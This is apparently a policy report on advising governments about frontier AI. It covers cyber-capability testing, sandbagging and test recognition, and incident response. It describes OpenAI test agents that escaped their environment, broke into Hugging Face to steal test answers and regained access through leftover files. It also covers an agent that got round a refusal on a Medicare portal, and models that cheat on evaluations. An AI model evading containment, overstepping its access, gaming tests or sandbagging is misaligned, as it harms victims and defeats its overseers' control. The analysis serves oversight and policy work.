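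Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance. They call this elicitation, which is unrelated to the structured elicitation of experts' estimates. The model needs software that lets it run commands and keep notes, clear instructions, and enough tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed both a model's score and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Testers who adapt their software in a hurry will probably underestimate the model's abilities.

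Models don't do the same thing every time, so testers run each task repeatedly. More computers allow more runs at once but don't shorten a single run. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. A tester who finds a setup mistake on the third day of a four-day test doesn't have time to restart and finish a typical run.

The transcripts record what the model did, so testers can use them to check whether its score reflects its ability. It may have succeeded by cheating or failed because a tool broke. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Even if most of those tokens came from the model rereading earlier text, nobody could read 12 such transcripts in four days. Testers therefore search them with software, then read the successes and near misses closely.

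If time runs short, it's better to drop some tasks than to leave transcripts unread. Dropping tasks narrows the answer, but testers who skip transcripts may not notice that the answer is wrong.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* covered AISI's results the following week, so AISI published them within 12 days of the announcement. AISI later described this work as pre-deployment testing, which suggests the testing started before 7 April.

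AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The testers gave Mythos Preview an average of five runs, with up to 50 million tokens each.

Small differences between such scores mean little. On 30 April AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which Digital Today reports as 71.4% on the hardest tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than four points within a month, which is more than the gap between the two models, so that gap doesn't justify telling a minister that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking.

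The range, called The Last Ones, was a more realistic test. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because it counts partial progress. A model that always stops at step 31 is much more worrying than one that always stops at step 2, although both have a success rate of zero.

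AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it access. AISI had reason to say "at least", because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. But the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

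AISI then received a newer version and reported that it had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second range which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. A minister who read AISI's first report in mid-April would therefore have learned about a weaker model than the one already in use.

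### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten don't mean that the true success rate is 30%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of runs (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

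The interval for the newer version's 6 in 10 is 31% to 83%, which overlaps with the first interval. If the two versions had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version's results on other tests are better evidence that it was stronger.

The uncertainty is easy to overlook when a model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is:

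(1 − p)ⁿ

Ten failures in a row rule out only true success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all ten runs (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 5%, testers need 59 runs without a success, the smallest number n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Runs, all failures | True success rate could still be |
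|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An institute could complete 59 runs in about two days, for about $10,000, by running 20 at a time. This assumes each run matches GPT-6.2 Astra's median on AISI's hardest range, which was 15.4 hours and $168. One after another, the runs would take 38 days. Failed runs may take longer, since the model keeps going until it gives up or reaches its limit. The institute would also need 20 copies of the range and a developer willing to let it run 20 agents at once.

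A test doesn't always need many attempts. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one success that a tester has checked is enough. Precision matters more if a decision depends on how often the model succeeds. AISI has released software that continues testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but both ends lead to much the same advice if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 11%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 90%, and at 60% a success is almost certain. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in AISI's range. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders.

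### What Epoch AI made of the evidence

Two months after AISI's report, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It considered separately whether the model was better at finding software flaws and whether it was better at exploiting known flaws.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This supports AISI's early judgement that the model was "a step up", but it isn't fully independent of that judgement, because AISI's own ranges were among the tests that contributed most to the jump.

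The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

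Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was more likely to be that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That would still save defenders a lot of time. But if older models could already find most of the flaws, restricting Mythos Preview would not keep attackers from finding them, and a minister's priority would be getting companies to repair known flaws faster.

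The review also explains part of the public argument. Some sceptics had seen tests of the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while others were discussing the stronger version, so both sides could be right about the version they had in mind.

### Zero Energy

By December AISI had a harder range, called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find and use a way into a company network where the designers have not planted one. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

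The models started on one machine with access to the network but no login details for it. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the research department's main administrator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate on this range above 78%, by the same method as for the failures (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). However, the phrase "every completed run" needs an explanation, because leaving out a run is fair if a computer crashed but makes the success rate look too high if the model was stuck when the run ended.

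AISI also disclosed that a wrong setting in the range's router had let the models fake connections from inside the network (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. Zorz lists other conditions that affect the result.

| Condition | What the test leaves open |
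|---|---|
| The router error | Whether the models could have got in from outside |
| Automatic protection, but no security team | Whether they could finish before someone stopped them |
| Safeguards off | What an ordinary customer could do |
| Some Windows protections off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | How they would do on a fully protected, current network |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | How well the result applies to most companies |
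| No human help and a limited budget | How much more a skilled attacker could do with the model |

The last condition makes the result an underestimate, while most of the others make the attack easier than a real one.

The router error invalidates the evidence for the first stage of the attack but not for the rest. AISI can still say that the models took control of a hardened network once they could reach its internal systems. A real attacker might get that access with a stolen password or an employee's help. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if Sol had the same advantage, since it failed anyway.

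If AISI had not disclosed the error, officials would have believed that the models could break in from outside, and anyone who later discovered the mistake would have had reason to doubt the whole report. AISI could now correct the router and repeat the test. At the median cost, ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would total less than $2,000.

The absence of a security team is harder to correct for. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was no better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%), although it was ahead on other tasks. A model that is excellent at breaking in but mediocre at avoiding detection could do much worse against defenders watching for it. AISI needs a range with defenders to measure how much worse.

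AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can either independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability, with the limits in the table, but weak evidence for the first because it involved one simulated company rather than many real systems.

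Some public accounts left out the limits. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the new tests, and added, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin's headline gave the time as five hours, but that was the fastest of the 12 runs, and the median was nearly three times as long.

The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. That was sound advice despite the router error, because better defences are useful whether an attacker starts inside or outside the network. A proposal to delay the release of GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed more evidence, especially on how well its safeguards worked.

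### Why failures prove less than successes

If a model takes over a network in a test and the transcript rules out cheating, the model has shown that it is capable of doing so. A failure doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the ability, because it can have many other causes, such as a small budget, unsuitable software, a refusal or a broken task. On Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

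An invented example shows how unequal the evidence is. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. If it does, a quick test has a 60% chance of bringing it out. If it doesn't, there is still a 1% chance of an apparent success, because the model cheated and nobody noticed. By Bayes' rule:

chance after a success = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 98%

chance after a failure = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 29%

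The success makes it almost certain that the model has the ability, while the failure leaves nearly a one in three chance that it does. More runs with the same setup may not help much. If the software prevents the model from using a tool it needs, the model will fail all 59 runs just as surely as it would fail ten.

Irregular's evaluation shows how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. In September 2026 the company reported that the abilities it had observed in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December AISI reported that the same model had beaten Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. The two findings are compatible, since the targets were different and Zero Energy lacked some protections. But an official who had shortened Irregular's sentence to "it can't attack hardened targets" would have been misled.

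A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so, it has to recognise that it is being tested, and recent models often can. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had put in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

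A successful attack is equally strong evidence of a model's abilities if the model recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy whether or not it knew that the network was simulated. But recognising the test weakens the evidence from a failed attack, and from tests of whether a model will follow the rules when nobody seems to be watching.

Test recognition can greatly weaken a test of conduct. AISI's directors said in their November letter that GPT-6.2 Astra had recognised tests in 85% of runs. Suppose that a model with the same recognition rate breaks no rules in 100 runs. If all 100 counted, its true rate of rule-breaking would be below about 3%. But only about 15 of the runs show what the model does when it hasn't recognised the test, and 15 runs without rule-breaking are consistent with a rate of up to 18%. Even 18% may be too low, because a model can recognise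 a test without writing that it has.

In 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but testers with only a few days can start with simpler checks. They can present the same task once as an exam and once as routine work, and compare the scores. They can look for easy tasks that the new model fails and its predecessor passed. They can also read the failed attempts for signs that the model found the right approach and then abandoned it without a reason. None of these checks can prove that a model performed as well as it could, but a suspicious result would justify asking the developer for more time.

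The note to officials should therefore state the conditions under which the model failed, for example "It failed to attack a hardened network in ten runs, with 100 million tokens each and no human help." That statement stays true if a later run succeeds, whereas "The model cannot attack a hardened network" does not. A minister can also see from it what another two days of testing might change.

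## Advice during an AI incident

During an AI incident, advisers may not have the launch date, copy of the model or self-designed test that they have before a model release. The harm may already be under way, its cause may be unknown, and the best evidence may be in the logs of a company that hasn't noticed anything wrong. Advisers have to recommend first steps before they know what happened, then revise their advice as the logs come in.

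### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off and no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said the agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

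| Date | Event | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 July | In under 13 hours, agents go from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of servers | Apparently nothing yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement, discloses it publicly | AI agents did it, but nobody knows whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected | Neither company suspects OpenAI's tests |
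| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and calls Hugging Face | Both realise they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public knows too |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the weekend of the attack. For most of that time OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report, and it called Hugging Face about a day after its own alert. A stricter duty to notify would have saved little time, but better monitoring could have saved more than a week.

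OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. In September, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported activity by the agents against Hugging Face in May, earlier than any previously known.

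Most of the known advice came from private organisations. OpenAI hired outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's July statement mentions a public AI institute taking part in the response, and the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

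### Is it real, and is it still going on?

On 16 July an adviser could have been confident that someone had broken into Hugging Face. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had already rebuilt the affected machines. It also said that AI agents had run the attack "end to end", which it had inferred from the pattern of activity. The inference turned out to be right, but an adviser should have reported it that day as the company's judgement.

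As with missile warnings, the best check is a second, independent record. OpenAI and Hugging Face got one on 20 July, when they compared their findings. Credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the theft, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The next question is whether the incident is continuing. A minister who asked Hugging Face on 16 July would have heard that the intruder was gone, which was true of its servers. But on 19 July, agents were still gaining new access inside OpenAI. The accurate answer on the 16th was "It has stopped at Hugging Face, and we don't know about anywhere else." Advisers should always say where an incident has stopped and how they know.

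### What caused it, and can it spread?

An AI incident can be misuse, where a person directs a model to do harm, or a malfunction, where the system does something nobody asked for. It can also be an ordinary attack in which AI played little or no part. The cause determines who can stop the incident at its source.

| Cause | Who can stop it at the source |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a model on the developer's computers | The developer, by cutting off the customer |
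| Misuse of an open-weight model | Nobody can withdraw the model, but police or hosting companies may be able to stop the people or servers using it |
| Malfunction in a developer's own test | The developer, by ending the test |
| Ordinary attack | Police and security services |

In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered two explanations, that the agents ran on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model. Both were wrong because the agents ran on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards that OpenAI itself had reduced. Advisers who had split 100% between those two explanations would have given the true cause no probability, so an early list of possible causes should include "something else" with a substantial probability.

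Responders can take some steps before they know what caused an incident. Hugging Face closed the entry point, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt machines without knowing whose agents it was dealing with.

The cause also affects how widely advisers should look for further harm. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as of security. If a weak barrier around the test had been the only fault, repairing it would have been enough. But a model that tends to work around barriers may have done so elsewhere, so the developer has to search its records of other tests.

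An AI incident can spread to other organisations, to more copies of the same model, or to other models. All three happened in July. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board they used to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found files that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this, because the files would have remained.

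### What would stop it, and what would stopping it break?

OpenAI began stopping the test soon after the alert, and on 20 July it blocked the test from running at all and cut many of its research systems' connections. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job using a model from the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. A company that says it has switched a model off may not have a complete list of where the model is running, so advisers should ask how it made the list.

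This model was easy to switch off because only a few OpenAI staff used it. The company said the drawback of its new controls was slower research. GPT-5.6 Sol had paying customers, but OpenAI could stop the copies involved without withdrawing the product because they were test versions.

Suspending a popular service would harm many more people, including those responding to the incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. A government that ordered every leading hosted model offline could leave other victims in the same position. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready to run locally, which would be sensible for an AI institute too.

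According to Tom's Hardware, US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic restored it with a filter that blocked one technique for finding software flaws. Advisers should ask on the first day of an incident whether a similar filter would be enough.

An invented example shows how to compare a filter with a full suspension. Suppose a service may be helping an attack. Suspending it costs £40 million a day and would prevent 95% of the damage. A filter costs £1 million a day and would prevent 70%. If p is the chance that the service really is helping the attack, and D is the daily damage it would then cause, suspension is better than the filter when:

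(0.95 − 0.70) × D × p > £39 million

If D is £100 million, the left side can't exceed £25 million, so the filter is better even if the advisers are certain. If D is £1 billion, suspension is better if p is above about 16%. The formula leaves out losses that have no agreed price, such as a hospital losing the use of its software.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a search that uncovered a case involving a government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian medicine spending. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information, the agent got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) gives the dates on which the news moved through the government.

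| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Access to first notice | 18 June to 10 September | 84 |
| First notice to the national cyber agency | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Cyber agency to prime minister | 15 to 19 or 20 September | 4 or 5 |
| Prime minister to public | 19 or 20 to 23 September | 3 or 4 |

OpenAI sent its notice to a public Medicare mailbox where researchers report possible security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and publicly criticised the delay and how the company gave notice. The criticism is fair, but about nine days passed inside the government after the email arrived. Staff who expect reports of possible flaws may not recognise a report that a company's AI has already got in.

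Reuters (2026), in *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website*, quoted Albanese as saying that three other government websites "may be impacted", but that "we're not confirming that that occurred". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles then said the agents' use of those sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. Albanese was right to state the limits of the evidence, though the names of the three sites could have been withheld until the logs were checked. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

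The government set up a taskforce to urgently review how it handles AI incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. By the end of September the government had told departments to urgently review other outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

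That was good advice even though the damage was small. People could see that another agent might try the same thing on another old website without knowing why this one had ignored a refusal.

### When the law requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets limits that depend on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

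The table shows when a report on the Hugging Face case would have been due if each rule had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 21 July |
| New York | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | 4 August |

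The agents took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July. Under three of the four rules, a government could have learned about it from the news.

California received no report under SB 53 because the state decided that none was due. Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may need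 to investigate for weeks to find out whether an incident meets all of these conditions.

New York and Illinois define the term the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. If New York officials interpreted it as California's did, New York's shorter deadline would not have led to a report either.

The incident report may contain very little. California requires it to state the nature of the incident, its date and whether a frontier model was involved, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state may pass the report on to the federal government but doesn't have to. An adviser would also need to know whether the incident is continuing, which version of the model is involved, where else it runs and which engineer to call.

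Reports like these are more useful for accountability. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Courts and legislators need a complete and accurate account and can wait months for it, but an adviser needs a partial account the same night. If that early account can be used as evidence of the company's fault, the company's lawyers will want to check every sentence before releasing it. It would help if the law separated the two, with a short first notice that nobody can use to prove liability and a full report later.

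### A notice within 24 hours

One proposal is to make developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, even if they don't yet know its cause. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires this for cybersecurity incidents in important industries, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

Arnold and Llerena support a short notice followed by a fuller report where rapid reporting would interfere with the response. But they think many incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, may allow slower deadlines, so that companies can concentrate on limiting the damage. OpenAI's full account, published after they wrote in July, weakens that example because agents were still gaining access inside OpenAI on 19 July and the company was still finding copies to shut down on 29 July. A two-line notice would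 also have taken an engineer just a few minutes.

False alarms are a better objection. A broad duty would produce many notices about trivial incidents, and officials might start ignoring them. How much this matters depends on the response each notice triggers. If companies send 300 notices a year and a duty officer spends two hours on each, the work takes 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. Having someone on duty day and night costs more because it takes about five people. If every notice led to a meeting of ministers, the system would collapse within weeks. The American missile warning staff held thousands of routine conferences without waking the president, and an AI incident desk could likewise close most cases after one call.

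*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists how to sort incident information among the choices the state must make. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that even OpenAI wants California to strengthen the law.

A 24-hour rule can't make a company report what it hasn't noticed, however its terms are defined. In July the victim, Hugging Face, knew before OpenAI did, and had told law enforcement by 16 July. Officials could then have phoned the few companies able to build such agents and asked each to search its records. OpenAI might not have found the answer before its own alert on the 19th, but the calls would have taken almost no effort and might have ended the incident up to three days earlier.

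### Plans for losing control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, calls for preparation to detect, escalate and contain incidents in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The Hugging Face case shows weaknesses in all three areas. OpenAI missed early signs, first contacted the victim only as a worried customer, and took until 29 July to find the last known copy.

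An emergency plan for loss of control should start when people observe something concrete, such as an agent using a system it has no permission to use. Arnold and Llerena argue that "loss of control" is too hard to define for a reporting law to depend on it, and the same applies to an emergency plan. If officials first have to agree that they have lost control, they will start the plan late.

Another RAND paper, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what governments could do if an AI system had already spread around the world. It examines shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer is pessimistic about all three. The first two would also do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect, which is a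 strong argument for spending money on early detection.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued for emergency powers over AI. These would let ministers order steps that were up to OpenAI in July. Britain already has the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage, for example to human welfare. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. The government did not use the Act's emergency powers even during the pandemic, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

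The main objection is that a minister could use a new power on a false alarm and cut off a service that millions of people rely on. The power would also do little about foreign developers or open weights. These objections apply much less to orders to preserve logs, answer questions or give testers access, because they do little harm if the alarm is false. Parliament could allow those orders on reasonable suspicion, but require stronger evidence for an order to suspend a service and make that order expire within days.

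China included AI risks in the national emergency plan it revised in February 2025, so officials there can handle an AI incident through the same system that covers natural disasters and epidemics. They don't have to debate whether AI belongs in emergency planning. But a general plan doesn't identify which engineer can stop a particular model, or what will fail when it stops.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

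Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Little else about the channel is public.

The Hugging Face case shows why the American and Chinese governments might need rapid technical advice during an AI incident. On 16 July the victim thought an unrestricted open-weight model might be responsible, and the best of those models are Chinese. In a tense week, an American official could have accused China based on that guess, even though the AI agents responsible belonged to a company in San Francisco.

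The case also shows that a denial over the channel would be weak evidence, even from a trusted caller. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI could honestly have said that it had no reason to think so. A government would know even less about what its companies' agents were doing. Exchanging details that both sides can check against their own logs, as the two companies did on 20 July, would be more useful. Each government would have to decide in advance which details it could share without exposing its own networks.

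A crisis channel between governments only helps if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. An AI incident could be over before two ministers agreed to talk, so the channel would work better between technical duty officers who are already authorised to speak to each other.

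## Independence and publication

An adviser who can reach a minister within the hour may still have reasons to soften the message. Public advisers depend on the ministers they serve, the companies they test, the people who fund them and the colleagues whose respect they want, and even honest advisers feel these pressures. Urgent advice involves many judgements on doubtful points, and when it is due the next day, nobody checks whether those judgements all favour the same side.

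### Four kinds of dependence

Advisers who depend on ministers may leave out options they expect ministers to dislike, as Britain's modellers did with lockdowns in early 2020. The risk is greater if the adviser also runs a policy, as Michael McBride did in Northern Ireland. Hallett (2025) found in *Core decision-making and political governance* that McBride and one colleague had a great deal of control over the advice that reached ministers in other departments. Frank Atherton, the chief medical officer for Wales, also worked for his government, but he told the inquiry that its policy did not constrain his guidance. The comparison rests partly on Atherton's own account, but it suggests that running a policy limits an adviser's independence more than working for a government does.

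Dependence on companies works differently, because a company can influence testers without threatening them. A tester who publishes a harsh result may soon need access to the same company's next model. Testers in a hurry also rely on the company's engineers to explain strange results, and may accept a reassuring explanation because they have no time to look for another.

Funders do most of their damage years before an emergency, by underfunding agencies. Public Health England, which ran health protection in England, had a budget of £287 million in the year before the pandemic. The government later allocated £37 billion to a new testing and tracing service. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget must have affected how it performed. In Northern Ireland, lack of capacity also led to a loss of independence. The Public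 Health Agency had been losing experienced staff since before 2018. In April 2020, amid doubts about the agency's figures for daily deaths, the health department took over some of the agency's functions. The department's top civil servant called this a "much more command and control-type approach".

A small circle of colleagues can skew advice even without outside pressure. McBride said that small jurisdictions can have "too many single critical points of failure", and Hallett added that few people in Northern Ireland, if any, could have challenged the advice. Scotland's advisory group, which officials recruited through existing networks, had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics. AI testing has the same problem, since many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the same few companies. An institute with two days to answer will phone specialists it already trusts,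 who probably learned the same methods and miss the same problems.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that including every possible group would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time for members to challenge each other. One or two outsiders assigned to find mistakes would take up much less time.

### The prime minister's advisers at SAGE

In April 2020 the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's most powerful political adviser, had attended SAGE. According to Hallett, Cummings attended four meetings in March and April, and Ben Warner, another Downing Street adviser, attended many, starting on 20 February. Vallance, as chair, invited such officials to observe. They were supposed to report back to their offices but not to join the debate.

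Bloomberg then reported that Cummings had pressed the scientists in March to support a faster lockdown. Downing Street denied that the two men had influenced the advice. The inquiry later concluded that earlier action would have saved lives. But if Bloomberg was right, the pressure was still a problem, because Boris Johnson needed to know whether the scientists had reached their view independently or had heard it first from his own office.

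Hallett saw value in letting officials listen, since they could tell absent ministers how strong the evidence was. She warned that their accounts should not replace the official minutes and papers. A simple safeguard would be to let political advisers hear the evidence and ask questions, but to record their questions and have the advisers leave before the scientists agree on their conclusions.

### Secret names and a rival group

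The public could not judge any of this at the time, because the government kept the names of SAGE's participants secret. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in early April 2020 that secrecy kept the scientists safe and shielded them from lobbying. His predecessor David King disagreed and set up Independent SAGE, a self-appointed group of scientists who streamed their meetings online. It first met on 4 May. The government published a list of SAGE's participants the same day, and at the end of May it released minutes going back to January.

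Independent SAGE gave the public a second opinion, and because it met in public, anyone could hear its members disagree. It didn't depend on ministers, but nobody outside the group had chosen its members, and its name made it easy to confuse with the official body. It also campaigned for particular policies, such as eliminating the virus, so listeners had to work out which of its statements were technical advice. Some of its members also sat on SPI-B, SAGE's behavioural group, which shows that scientists can advise in private and speak in public during the same emergency.

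From then on the government published SAGE's minutes during the emergency, usually after some weeks. On 12 October it published the minutes of the 21 September meeting, which put a "circuit breaker" on the shortlist. The opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for one the next day. Ministers could still change their minds when the minutes came out, but it was too late to prevent the infections of the previous three weeks.

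Much advice stayed private even after this change. Tom Sasse of the Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that the chief scientific and medical advisers also advised ministers outside SAGE, and that the records of that advice were not public (Davis, 2021). Some advice may never have been written down, so nobody could later check whether ministers followed it. Public Health Wales has no comprehensive record of what it told the Welsh government early in the pandemic, because the government did not adopt a systematic way of requesting its advice until October 2020.

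### The case for private discussion

Scientists need to be able to say something tentative, hear why it's wrong and change their minds. They may not do this if a clumsy sentence could end up on the evening news, especially when some are already receiving death threats. Ministers also need a little time to consider advice before defending their response. Publishing an option such as closing the banks could cause the panic that the closure was meant to prevent.

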